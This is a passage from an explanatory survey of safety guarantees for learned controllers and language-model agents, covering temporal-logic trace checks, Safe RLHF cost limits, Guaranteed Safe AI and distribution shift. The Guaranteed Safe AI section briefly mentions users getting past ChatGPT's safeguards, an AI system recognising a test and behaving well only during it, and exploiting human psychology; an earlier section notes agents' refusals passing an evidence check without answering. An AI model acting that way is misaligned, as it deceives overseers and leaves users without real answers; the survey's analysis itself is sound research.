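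*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur et al., 2021) proves that no reinforcement-learning algorithm can give the usual finite-sample guarantee for safety properties of this kind when the system's transition probabilities are unknown. Such a guarantee states in advance how many samples are enough to find a nearly optimal policy with high probability. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2022) extends the result by showing that, for properties in linear temporal logic, such a guarantee is possible only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a run satisfies the property.

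For example, a machine might have two controllers, one that never fails and one that has a one-in-a-million chance of failing at each step, and the designer doesn't know which is which. If the machine runs forever, the second controller is certain to fail eventually. But if she tests each controller for 10,000 steps, she has a 99% chance of seeing no failures and having to guess which controller is safe.

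More data would settle this case, but for any number of steps she chooses in advance, the failure probability could be too small to detect. A time limit removes this problem because a controller that rarely fails within the limit does little harm if chosen by mistake. Over 300 steps, the worse controller fails in only 0.03% of runs.

If the designer also knows that a controller's chance of failing at each step is either zero or at least one in a thousand, 2,995 steps without a failure are enough to rule out the second possibility at 95% confidence. The nested reachable sets described earlier can still prove safety for an unlimited time, because they rely on equations for the machine instead of samples.

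### Comparing proofs and failure rates

A proof over a set of scenarios rules out failure in all of them, even the unlikely ones, whereas a bound on the failure rate allows some failures and has some chance of being wrong. The braking car's accurate model has an 8.8% failure rate, so it could pass a test with a 10% tolerance but could not be proved safe. Because 8.8% is close to 10%, the designer would need several thousand calibration scenarios to have a good chance of approving the model.

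A failure rate, unlike a proof, depends on how often each condition occurs. An average failure rate can also hide a dangerous condition. A car that fails in 5% of all scenarios could fail every time in fog if 5% of the scenarios are foggy. The designer can set a separate limit on failures in fog, but needs enough foggy calibration scenarios to test that limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend learn-then-test to several limits at once.

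Statistical tests can handle any network the designer can simulate, including one that reads camera images. Their main limitation is that they need many runs to establish very low failure rates. Even with the exact calculation, showing that a network fails in at most one scenario in a million takes about three million scenarios without a failure. At 16 seconds each, simulating them on one machine would take about a year and a half.

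A designer can combine the two kinds of guarantee by proving that an aircraft is safe as long as the network's errors stay within certain limits, then using calibration scenarios to bound how often a run exceeds those limits. The aircraft can fail only in those runs, so the same bound applies to its failure rate.

The combined bound can be very loose because the errors have to stay within the limits for the whole run. In the camera landings that Li and colleagues simulated, an average of about 14 estimates per landing fell outside the perception contract, so the combined bound would probably be uninformative. Counting crashes directly would be more informative. If the 30 successful landings were independent samples from the accepted conditions, we could conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate was at most 9.5%.

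## Language models and agents

An agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a search engine, a file editor or a payment system. A program runs each tool call that the model writes and adds the result to the model's next input, so an agent works in a closed loop, like TaxiNet. A scenario is the user's request together with whatever the tools would return. Each run leaves a trace, an ordered list of tool calls with their arguments and results. A system-level specification can be a rule about the trace, such as that a customer-service agent must look up an order before refunding it.

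A short program can check that rule and return the same result every time. It can also check for forbidden calls, and a verifier can check whether a driving plan obeys traffic rules. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a response is harmless or honest. Developers instead use another model to score responses, so any guarantee they obtain applies to the score rather than to harmlessness or honesty itself.

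Some systems combine language models with formal rules. *MENTOR* (2026) describes a program that uses language models to translate an agent's manual into temporal-logic rules, then blocks tool calls that would break them. Because requests and some tool results are in ordinary language, another language model has to label them as formal events while the agent runs. The program checks the rules exactly, but if the labelling model wrongly records that a customer has agreed to a charge, a forbidden call can pass. The translation can also be wrong, and an agent that follows a mistranslated rule may still do the wrong thing. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, cites several other tools that turn ordinary language into temporal logic.

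A mechanical check can also fail to measure the intended property. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, asked agents to find functions and classes in software projects. Their program accepted an answer if every name, file path and number in it had appeared in a tool result. They compared it with a language model that judged whether the trace supported every claim in the answer. The program accepted 20.9% of answers and the model accepted 6.4%. The two agreed on 77.6% of traces, but two checks with those acceptance rates would agree on about 75% by chance.

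The program also accepted refusals, because they name nothing for it to check. When the prompt told agents to answer only from evidence or refuse, the program accepted more answers from the two larger models, but most of the additional ones were refusals, which satisfy the rule without answering the question.

### Fine-tuning on a model checker's verdicts

Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, used temporal logic to change a language model's weights. Their model writes driving plans, and their method has six steps:

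1. Ask the model several times for the steps of a task, such as turning right at a traffic light.
2. Ask it to rewrite the steps using a fixed list of ten observations, such as "car from left", and four actions: stop, turn left, turn right and go straight.
3. Convert the rewritten steps into an automaton, a diagram of states with conditions for moving between them.
4. Combine this with an automaton of the surroundings, in which lights change and cars and pedestrians come and go.
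5. Run a model checker, a verifier that explores every possible run of the combined automaton, on each of 15 traffic rules.
6. For each pair of plans for the same task, label the one that satisfies more rules as preferred, and fine-tune the model on these pairs.

In one example, the original model's plan was to wait for a green light, check for a car from the left, check for a pedestrian on the right, and then turn. The model checker found a run in which the light turned red and a car arrived while the vehicle was checking for pedestrians. The plan didn't include checking the left again, so the vehicle turned in front of the car. After fine-tuning, the model's plan checked for the car and the pedestrian in the same step, just before turning, and satisfied every rule.

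The fine-tuning method, direct preference optimisation, uses the loss

*loss = −ln σ( β · [ ln(P(w)/P₀(w)) − ln(P(l)/P₀(l)) ] ),*

where w is the preferred plan and l the other one. P is the probability that the model being trained gives to a plan, P₀ is the probability under the original model, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The constant β controls how far the model may move from the original. The verdicts affect the loss only by deciding which plan is w. A plan that satisfies 15 rules therefore beats one that satisfies 14 by as much as it beats one that satisfies three, and running a red light counts the same as any other violation.

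Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B, a model with seven billion weights, on about 3,000 pairs. The share of rules that the model's plans satisfied rose from 60% to above 90%, and it also rose on tasks outside the training data. In a driving simulator, the vehicle followed each of the five rules tested in a larger share of runs after fine-tuning.

A plan that passes the model checker satisfies the rules in every run of the combined automaton, provided that each action succeeds. This proof covers only that plan, so a designer would have to check each new plan the fine-tuned model writes and reject those that fail. An average of 90% also doesn't show how many plans satisfy all 15 rules. If plans broke each rule 10% of the time, independently of the others, only 21% would satisfy them all.

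The proof also depends on the translation in step 2, which the language model does itself. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the translation can introduce mistakes, and they intend the fine-tuning to make these mistakes rarer. The rules need care too, because a plan that always stops would satisfy all five of their example rules.

### Rewarding an agent for following a procedure

Elkoussy and Perez trained an agent on its complete traces. They wrote rules in a form of temporal logic that can also refer to the data in tool calls, such as "the agent must eventually write back every file it reads". Each rule has a weight, and the score for a trace is

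*C = 1 − (weight of the broken rules) / (weight of all the rules).*

They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion weights, by reinforcement learning on 300 small tasks, with 16 attempts at each. Half the reward came from the rule score, a quarter from the final answer, and a quarter from how closely the trace matched a correct one.

| Test tasks | Rule score before | Rule score after | Correct answers before | Correct answers after |
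|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of procedure left out of training (39 tasks) | 0.628 | 0.803 | 7.7% | 46.2% |
| Familiar procedures with new tool names (39 tasks) | 0.647 | 0.772 | 23.1% | 61.5% |
| Full benchmark (360 tasks) | 0.562 | 0.775 | 13.4% | 57.2% |

The gains on unfamiliar procedures and tool names suggest that the model learned more than particular sequences of calls. It's harder to say how much the temporal-logic rules contributed. The other half of the reward also favoured correct runs, and the program generated each task's rules from the correct trace, so all three parts rewarded much the same behaviour. The tools only did arithmetic, and even after training the model gave no correct answers on one kind of task, which had branches inside nested loops.

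A run can also score high despite a serious violation. In one of their tasks, the rules have a total weight of 46.5, so breaking one rule with a weight of 1 lowers the score only to 0.98. That may be acceptable in a training reward, which should give partial credit. For a rule such as "never delete customer records", the designer should separately count the runs that break it, and could use learn-then-test to limit how often this happens.

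The same rules can block calls while the agent runs. A program can stop a forbidden call before it happens, but it can't tell that the agent has broken an "eventually" rule until the run ends. When the program blocked violations with a warning but allowed a call if the agent repeated it, rule scores rose for five of seven models and fell slightly for the other two. Ending the run after repeated violations, which left agents no chance to recover, gave lower scores than the warnings for six of the seven models and lower scores than no blocking for three.

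Other work applies formal checks to a model's reasoning. In *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* (2026), the model writes formal versions of its reasoning, and a verifier's feedback contributes to the training reward. The property being checked concerns the argument, and a valid argument can still lead an agent to take a harmful action.

### Fine-tuning under a limit on harm

Chatbot developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, and the developers train a reward model to predict their choices, then train the language model to score well on it. If people judge helpfulness and harmlessness together, a very helpful answer to a dangerous question might still score well.

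In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and label a response "safe" only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The researchers trained one model to predict helpfulness and another, the cost model, to score harmful responses above zero and safe ones below zero. They then fine-tuned Alpaca-7B over three rounds to be as helpful as possible while keeping its cost score within a limit.

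They first required every response to every prompt to have a cost of at most zero. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, they then required only that the average cost be at most zero. If nine responses have a cost of −3 and the tenth has a cost of +20, the average is −0.7 and the model passes, although one response in ten is very harmful. Before training began, the specification had therefore replaced harmlessness with a learned score and applied the limit to the average instead of to every response.

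Safe RLHF gives no guarantee that the finished model meets even the average limit. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added one by using a Seldonian test. They set some prompts aside and trained the model on the rest, with a stricter limit so that it would be more likely to pass. They then scored its responses to the m remaining prompts and calculated

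*upper bound = average cost + t · s/√m,*

where s is the standard deviation of the costs and t depends on the error probability. The model passes if the bound is within the limit.

Suppose the average cost is −0.3, the standard deviation is 5, the limit is 0 and the error probability is 10%. The model passes with 4,000 test prompts, because the upper bound is about −0.2, but fails with 100, because the bound rises to about +0.35.

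In 30 trials with a model of 1.5 billion weights, the algorithm never returned a model whose average cost was over the limit. This is consistent with the promised error probability of 10%, but every candidate passed the test, so the trials don't show how well the test rejects unsafe models. Chittepu and colleagues also tried five limits from 0 down to −12 with a model of three billion weights. Their algorithm met all five and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, but they ran only one trial for each limit.

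The algorithm is guaranteed, with at least 90% probability, not to return a model whose average score from the cost model is over the limit. This assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts and that the average of the test scores is roughly normally distributed, which is reasonable with thousands of prompts. The guarantee doesn't cover individual responses or what people would think of them. Training can lead the language model to give responses that the cost model wrongly scores as harmless, and testing on new prompts won't reveal this because the same cost model scores the responses.

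The limit is also hard to interpret. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons between responses, leaving out the part of Dai and colleagues' loss that separates safe responses from harmful ones at zero. Adding 5 to every score would leave all the comparisons unchanged, so this loss doesn't make zero the boundary between safe and harmful. They also had GPT-4 compare their model's responses with Safe RLHF's on 100 new prompts. GPT-4 rated their model's response less harmful in 46 cases and more harmful in 29. This is useful evidence from a different judge, but the statistical guarantee doesn't cover it.

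More recent work focuses on the training algorithm. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives two algorithms that learn from people's comparisons without a separate reward model and proves that they converge. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also requires every version of the model used during training to meet the harmlessness limits with high probability. These limits apply to expected harm, so an individual response can still be harmful.

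### Choosing a prompt with error control

A designer who can't change a model's weights can still choose its prompt or its decoding settings, such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Farzaneh and Simeone, for example, selected a prompt for a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. From 100 candidates, they wanted the shortest prompt with an error rate of at most 20%, because longer prompts cost more to run.

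One study used 1,000 labelled reviews to narrow down candidate prompts and arrange them in a graph, with those expected to be most reliable at the top. It then tested the prompts on another 1,000 reviews, starting at the top and skipping everything below a prompt that failed. GPT-4 Turbo helped arrange the graph by guessing which of two prompts would work better. Whether a prompt passed still depended on the human labels, so bad guesses could make the search less effective but couldn't invalidate the guarantee. Over 100 random splits of the data, this method consistently found shorter prompts than ordinary learn-then-test.

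The guarantee limits the false discovery rate to 10%, so on average at most 10% of the approved prompts have an error rate above 20%. This is weaker than the learn-then-test guarantee described earlier, which covers the whole approved list. A list that always contains nine good prompts and one bad one meets the 10% limit, but if the bad prompt is the shortest, the designer deploys a bad prompt every time. This is a realistic concern because shorter prompts tend to be less reliable.

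A designer who wants a guarantee for the prompt she deploys can use the Bonferroni correction instead. With 100 prompts and an overall error probability of 10%, a prompt passes if its p-value is at most 0.001, which under Hoeffding's formula means at most 141 errors on the 1,000 reviews. The guarantee still holds if she chooses the shortest prompt that passes.

The same method could choose a prompt for an agent. The designer would replace the reviews with complete tasks and count the runs that break a rule. As with networks in a closed loop, each prompt would need its own runs.

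### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a much more ambitious use of specifications, in which AI systems come with a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee relies on a world model that describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. It can be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a limit that becomes accurate with enough computation.

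They argue that testing can't provide enough confidence in a very capable system. Testers can miss failures. For example, OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release. A system might also recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. They compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but engineers with better theory have since cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

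The proposal depends on specifications that nobody has written yet. To prove that a system never takes an action that could plausibly harm a person, a designer needs formal definitions of harm and causation. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that both are hard to formalise in general, and suggest using several specifications or a probability distribution over them. If the system learns its specification from data, the proof again relies on a learned judgement in place of the property, and is only as reliable as that judgement.

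The world model is at least as difficult. They want it to cover every future effect relevant to safety and, where possible, to include more behaviour than could really occur. Too much caution can make synthesis impossible, as it did for the braking car when the environment model included a slick road. If a world model allows people to react in almost any way to an AI system's advice, the only acceptable system might be one that never gives advice.

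According to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal, the two most substantial critiques are a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, and a written critique by Andrew Dickson, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. One commenter on the post called it "risible" to claim that world models could be both sound and precise enough to be useful, or that anyone could specify and verify significant safety properties. Another participant agreed that most of the plan was at an early stage, but thought AI could help make ordinary software more secure. That is a more modest goal, and software is easier to model than society.

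Defenders of Guaranteed Safe AI had suggested the approach for AI systems that might be able to exploit human psychology. A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could build a sound model of human psychology, or write a specification that rules out exploiting it. This objection is hard to answer because the verifier can only check for forms of influence that the world model includes.

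A critic thought that the approach promised a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe pointed out that a specification can allow a stated probability of harm. This answers the critic's objection, but a probability calculated from a bad world model is no more reliable than a proof based on one.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents should learn world models that a verifier can analyse, and should correct those models as they gain experience. According to the survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a world model that predicts accurately can still lead to unsafe decisions because of errors in memory, planning or feedback.

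None of the projects described here trained a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) against a formal property of the system people would use it in. The driving, tool-use and harmlessness experiments fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. Elkoussy and Perez's project came closest because it used temporal-logic rules about complete runs of an agent, but it used a small model and artificial tools.

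## Whether guarantees carry over to unseen scenarios

All the guarantees described so far are relative to an environment model, but people use the machine in scenarios that nobody simulated. Whether a guarantee still holds there depends on how those scenarios differ from the ones the designer assumed.

### Four meanings of "unseen"

The braking car example shows why the meaning of "unseen" matters. With w = 0.9, the car starts braking 44.4 m from the obstacle and provably meets its specification for every deceleration from 5 to 8 m/s².

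An unseen scenario may be an untested point inside the proved set. For example, the proof covers a road that allows 6.3 m/s², so nobody needs to test it. The certified regions that verifiers compute for neural controllers cover untested states in the same way.

The unseen scenario may instead be a fresh draw from the same distribution. When braking is spread evenly between 5 and 8 m/s², the accurate model (w = 1) fails in 8.8% of scenarios, and it will keep failing at about that rate as long as the mix of roads stays the same. A statistical guarantee covers this case, but only on average, so the next drive could still fail.

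The scenario may also come from a shifted distribution. In a wet season that spreads maximum braking evenly between 5 and 6 m/s², the accurate model's failure rate triples to 26%. The proof for w = 0.9 still holds because it covers all these roads. But it doesn't cover a road that allows only 4 m/s², where the car with w = 0.9 needs 50 m to stop. The car hits the obstacle at about 24 km/h and misses its 2 m requirement by 7.6 m.

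Finally, the environment model may be unable to express the new condition. The braking example has one variable, the road surface, and a fixed speed of 20 m/s. At 25 m/s on a wet road, the car needs 62.5 m to stop, and w = 0.9 gives it only 44.4 m. The designer can't use her environment model to work out how likely this is until she thinks to add speed to it.

### What a guarantee needs in order to transfer

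A designer needs four premises besides the guarantee to conclude that the real machine will behave as people want. The table shows what happens to each kind of guarantee when one of these premises is false.

| Premise | Proof over a set of scenarios | Bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| The property describes what people want | Still true, but of the wrong property | Still true, but of the wrong property |
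| The simulator or equations match the machine | Applies only to the equations, unless the proof allows for their error | Applies only to the simulator |
| The scenarios represent those met in use | Survives any change of mix inside the set, but not a scenario outside it | Can fail as soon as the mix changes |
| The model and the rest of the system stay the same | No longer applies | No longer applies |

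The parked car described earlier passes every test against its property and violates only the first premise.

The last premise is easy to violate by accident. If another team lowers the car's braking threshold from 40 m to 35 m to make the ride smoother, a car with w = 0.9 starts braking at 38.9 m and hits the obstacle on a wet road, even though the network is unchanged.

A designer can make a proof cover more scenarios, but fewer models will then qualify. Extending the braking range down to 4 m/s² leaves only values of w between about 0.727 and 0.769. With any of these values, the car stops at least 27 m short of the obstacle on a dry road, close to the 30 m limit.

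### Simulated tests and track tests

Checking a simulator is expensive because it requires running the real machine. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) checked one against a real self-driving car, in a project separate from Fremont's work on TaxiNet. They built a detailed virtual copy of a test track in California and used VerifAI to look for dangerous scenarios in which the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses and hesitates partway. Three numbers describe each scenario: when the pedestrian sets off, how far they walk before stopping, and how long they hesitate. The property required the centres of the car and the pedestrian to stay more than 2.5 m apart.

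About 2% of 1,294 simulated tests violated the property. The researchers repeated seven of the tests on the track, with a dummy on a motorised platform as the pedestrian. Two of the seven had failed in simulation, three had passed but were close to failing tests, and two had passed comfortably.

| Result in simulation | Track runs | Safe on the track | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 3 | 5 |
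| Safe | 15 | 14 | 1 |

The track runs matched 62.5% of the simulator's unsafe results and 93.3% of its safe ones. In one of the unsafe track runs, the car hit the dummy. If the simulator's results had no bearing on the track results, and the runs were independent, there would be only about a 1% chance of so many of the unsafe track runs coming from tests that failed in simulation.

This is good evidence that simulation can help choose track tests, but much weaker evidence that a failure rate measured in the simulator applies to the real car. The 15 runs in the second row come from only five tests, and even 15 independent runs with one failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 28%.

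The distances matched less closely than the verdicts. In one track run the car came within 1.9 m of the dummy, compared with 5.9 m in simulation. In five track runs of another test, the closest distance ranged from 3.4 m to 14.4 m. The equipment caused some of this variation, because the crew had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out.

To reduce the effect of the equipment, Fremont and colleagues simulated each of four track runs five more times, using the dummy's actual movements. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod metric, which gives the worst deviation between two timed paths, in metres or seconds. The simulated paths differed from the real ones by about 5 to 11 on average, and from one another by about 1 to 4.

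A designer who knew a reliable upper limit on this deviation could transfer a result from the simulator to the road by requiring a larger satisfaction margin. For example, if the car can be 5 m from where the simulator puts it, a simulated run must exceed the 2.5 m requirement by at least 5 m. The largest margin among the seven simulated tests was 3.45 m, so none would have qualified. Fremont and colleagues concluded that their simulator was not yet accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

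They also looked for the causes of the six unsafe runs. In four, the planning software seemed to be at fault, typically because it kept switching between giving way and going first. They attributed only the collision to perception, because the software had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. Perception is the part most likely to depend on how realistic the simulated sensor data are.

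Track tests take too long to simply replace the simulator. Setup took about eight people half a day, and roughly 25 runs took another half-day. At that pace, the 2,995 failure-free runs needed to show a failure rate of at most 0.1% would take about 120 half-days.

### A simple bound for a shifted distribution

Let P be the distribution of scenarios used in design, Q the distribution met in use, and F the set of scenarios in which the finished model fails. The total variation distance between P and Q is

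*d = the largest value of |Q(A) − P(A)| over all sets of scenarios A.*

Since F is one of those sets,

*Q(F) ≤ P(F) + d.*

If the distance between the mix of design scenarios and the mix in use is 0.1, replacing 10% of the design scenarios is enough to match the mix in use. A model that fails in 5% of the design scenarios then fails in at most 15% of the scenarios in use. At worst, the model passes all the scenarios that are removed and fails all their replacements.

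This worst case can happen. The car in the earlier example fails only in fog, which makes up 5% of the design scenarios but 15% of those in the town where the car is sold. If nothing else differs, the distance is 0.1 and the failure rate is exactly 15%. If 10% of scenarios had changed from overcast to sunny instead, the distance would also be 0.1, but the failure rate would stay at 5%.

The bound can also be very loose. In the braking example, the wet season is at a distance of two thirds from the original distribution, so the upper bound on the accurate model's failure rate is 75%, but the actual rate is 26%.

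Designers rarely know the distance. They have to choose a model before they have seen much of the new distribution, and even with data the distance is hard to estimate. Dividing each of the six numbers that describe a TaxiNet scenario into ten ranges gives a million combinations. If all of these were equally likely, two samples of 10,000 scenarios from the same distribution would share only about 1% of their scenarios, so comparing them directly would give a distance of about 0.99 when the true distance is zero.

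Total variation distance also counts differences that don't affect the network. If a person can always tell a simulated image from a photograph, the distance between the two kinds of image is 1, the largest possible value. The bound then allows a failure rate of 100%, even if the network responds to both in the same way.

A designer who knows which condition has changed can do better by measuring failures separately for each condition. Suppose fog makes up 5% of scenarios, and a car fails in 40% of foggy scenarios and 3.2% of the rest, or about 5% overall. If fog becomes three times as common, the overall failure rate rises to 0.15 × 40% + 0.85 × 3.2%, or 8.7%. This calculation assumes that foggy scenarios become more frequent but are otherwise the same, so it would not hold if the fog were also denser.

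### From a simplified model to a full one

In some machines, a designer can use knowledge of how the machine is built to bound the distance between training and unseen scenarios. Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, study machines with two layers, such as a quadrotor whose tilt determines how it moves. They train a flight policy on a simplified model in which the quadrotor reaches any commanded tilt instantly. In the full model, a separate controller turns the quadrotor to that tilt, and the actual tilt lags behind the command.

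Their theorem limits how much safety this lag can cost:

*probability of staying safe up to time T ≥ 1 − δ − L · (e₀ + β·D) / (1 − α)*

- δ is the failure rate allowed in the simplified model.
- e₀ is the average difference between the actual and commanded tilt at the start.
- α and β describe the tilt controller. At each step, the average error is at most α times the previous error plus β times the average change in the command.
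- D is an upper limit on the sum of those average changes over the whole run.
- L limits how much a given tilt error can change the distribution of the quadrotor's next position and velocity, measured by total variation distance.

The theorem also assumes that the quadrotor's position and velocity do not affect how its tilt responds, that both models agree whenever the tilt equals its command, and that runs of both models start from the same distribution.

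The proof bounds the distance between runs of the two models by adding up the contribution of each step, which is at most L times the current tilt error. Because errors shrink by a factor of α at each step, an initial error of e₀ contributes at most e₀ + αe₀ + α²e₀ + … = e₀/(1 − α) to the summed tilt error. Each change in the command contributes in the same way. Applying the simple shift bound to the total distance gives the result.

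With L = 2 per radian, α and β both 0.5, no initial error and δ = 2.5%, the guarantee is 97.5% minus twice D. If the commands change by a total of 0.05 radians (about three degrees), the guarantee falls to 87.5%. At 0.5 radians, it is below zero and therefore useless. Every small correction adds to D, so the guarantee gets weaker on long flights. A designer can compensate by training with a smaller δ, but only while twice D is small.

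Rabiei and colleagues tested a policy that had to fly a simulated quadrotor to a target without crossing a line. They ran it with tilt controllers of different speeds and damping, from 100 starting conditions each. The policy failed only with slow, lightly damped controllers, which also tracked the commands worst. It had no failures with the others, although 100 successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3%.

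These results support the link between tracking and safety, but they don't test the bound. The printed equations for the quadrotor have no random term, so even a tiny tilt error leads to a different next state. The total variation distance is then 1, and no finite L satisfies the assumption.

### Measuring how far scenarios move

Total variation distance treats the difference between roads that allow braking at 5.3 m/s² and 5.2 m/s² the same as the difference between ice and dry asphalt. Wasserstein distance accounts for the size of the difference. It is the smallest average change to the scenarios that turns one distribution into the other, so if every road loses 0.1 m/s² of braking, the distance is 0.1 m/s².

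We can use the Wasserstein distance to calculate how much protection a safety margin gives. Suppose every design scenario is at least s away from the nearest scenario in which the model fails. Turning a share q of the scenarios into failures then requires an average change of at least q × s. If the Wasserstein distance between the design scenarios and the new ones is ρ, the new failure rate is therefore at most ρ/s.

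| w | Fails when braking drops below | Distance s from the design range | Highest failure rate after a shift of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40/42 ≈ 0.952 | 5 m/s² | 0 | no limit |
| 0.9 | 4.71 m/s² | 0.29 | 35% |
| 0.8 | 4.17 m/s² | 0.83 | 12% |

All three models pass in every scenario from 5 to 8 m/s², so a proof over that range doesn't distinguish between them.

Herceg and Antunes (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, include this kind of protection in training. They extend the PAC-Bayes bound from the training distribution to every distribution within a Wasserstein distance ρ of it:

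*average cost in use ≤ average training cost + ρ · L + complexity term.*

Here L is the maximum rate at which the cost can change with the disturbances, averaged over the controllers that training might draw. The complexity term is similar to the one in the original method.

Training minimises the whole right-hand side, so it favours controllers that are less sensitive to disturbances. Majumdar and colleagues had also extended their bound to shifted distributions. In that version, according to Herceg and Antunes, the penalty for the shift did not depend on the controller, so choosing a different controller could not reduce it.

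The theorem assumes that the training samples are independent, that the cost never jumps as the disturbances change, and that extreme costs are no more common than under a normal distribution. A pass/fail cost does jump, so the theorem bounds the average cost instead of the failure rate. For linear systems, L is the largest factor by which the closed loop can amplify a disturbance, and a program can calculate it.

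Herceg and Antunes tested the method on a simple linear system over ten steps. The ordinary bound was too low for the shifted test data at every training-set size they tried, while the robust bound held. The robust controller also had a lower cost on the shifted data. The radius ρ was 0.08, and a typical training disturbance had a total size of about 0.09, so the method allowed for quite a large shift.

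But they chose a test shift inside the radius ρ, where the theorem guarantees that the bound holds with high probability. In practice, a designer would have to choose ρ without knowing the shift. The guarantee doesn't apply if ρ is too small, while too large a value makes the controller overcautious and the bound too high to be useful.

### When a new controller causes the shift

A new controller can shift the distribution even if the weather and roads stay the same, because it takes the machine into different states. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2026) studies this problem for controllers that rely on a learned model of the machine. The controller enforces a barrier condition with an allowance, r, for the learned model's error. If the error stays below r throughout a run, the machine stays safe.

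Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can estimate how large r should be. The designer might run the machine 200 times and record the largest model error in each run. To cover a new run with 90% probability, she would set r to the 181st smallest of these errors. This works if the new run comes from the same distribution as the other 200. But putting the new value of r into the controller changes how the machine moves, so the next run comes from a different distribution.

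The paper includes an example in which redesigning a controller to allow for calibrated model error makes a safe system unsafe. The state x must never fall below zero. The learned model predicts that a positive command raises x, when it actually lowers x. The original controller gives a small negative command, so x rises and every run is safe. Calibration on these runs finds a large model error. The new controller allows for this error by pushing harder in the direction that the model predicts will raise x, which sends x below zero with probability 1. The example is artificial, but it proves that calibrating the error on a safe controller's runs isn't enough to guarantee that a new controller will be safe.

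Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues change the controller in small steps and add an allowance for each step. If q is the value from calibration under the current controller and r is the current allowance, the next one must satisfy

*r′ ≥ q + κ · |r′ − r|,*

where κ limits how much the model error can grow when the allowance changes. With r = 2, q = 1.5 and κ = 0.3, the smallest r′ is about 1.62, whereas calibration alone would give 1.5. The designer then collects new runs under the new controller and repeats the process.

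The guarantee requires limits on how sharply the machine, the learned model and the controller respond to changes. The simple formula for r′ requires κ below 1, and the proof that the process converges requires κ below one third. The calculated value of κ grows exponentially with the length of the run, so it can be far too conservative for long runs. The guarantee covers only shifts that the controller causes, so the distribution of starting states and the equations governing the machine must stay the same.

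In one test, a simulated robot crossed a maze with 17 round obstacles. The allowance was meant to cover the model error in at least 90% of runs. It covered the error in 66.8% of runs when calibrated once, 87.2% when recalibrated without the extra term, and 99.8% with the full method. These results show that ignoring the shift can invalidate the statistical bound. However, the robot avoided the obstacles in every run with all three methods, so the test does not show that the new method prevents collisions.

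The coverage is high partly because the method is conservative. To be 95% confident in its calibration sample, it uses the 198th of 200 ranked values instead of the 181st.

Several conformal methods address shifts from other causes. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues point out that some of these require knowing exactly how far the distribution can move. Others reweight the calibration runs, which requires estimating how much more or less common each scenario has become. Methods that keep adjusting during use can follow any shift but generally lose the probability guarantee for the controller.

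### Controllers for unseen patients

Patients vary in ways that a controller can't observe directly, such as how strongly they respond to insulin. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used eight constrained reinforcement-learning algorithms to train controllers, each on one simulated diabetes patient, and tested them on others. The controllers recommend insulin doses and meals, and the simulated patient may or may not follow the advice.

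For each combination of three age groups and three treatment types, they trained on a single patient and tested on nine others. Runs lasted one day in training and seven in testing. The main measure was time in range, the percentage of time that blood glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

| Algorithm | Training patients | Unseen patients | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −11.7 |
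| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | −12.7 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | −10.6 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | −10.1 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | −10.5 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | −8.9 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | −8.4 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | +2.0 |

On unseen patients, seven of the eight algorithms lost between 8.4 and 12.7 percentage points of time in range. A loss of ten points means another 2.4 hours a day outside the safe range. Kwon and colleagues give a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5 as examples of the safety requirements. On average, these seven algorithms met both requirements on the training patients and neither on the unseen ones. The eighth, PCPO, did badly on both groups of patients, so its small gain is weak evidence of how well it transfers.

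Training on one patient is a severe test. The total variation distance between one patient and nine different ones is 1, so any result would have been consistent with the simple shift bound. The study is strong evidence, at least in this simulator, that meeting a constraint in training doesn't ensure meeting it on new patients. It doesn't show how much of the gap would remain after training on a hundred varied patients, as a designer with a good environment model would try to do.

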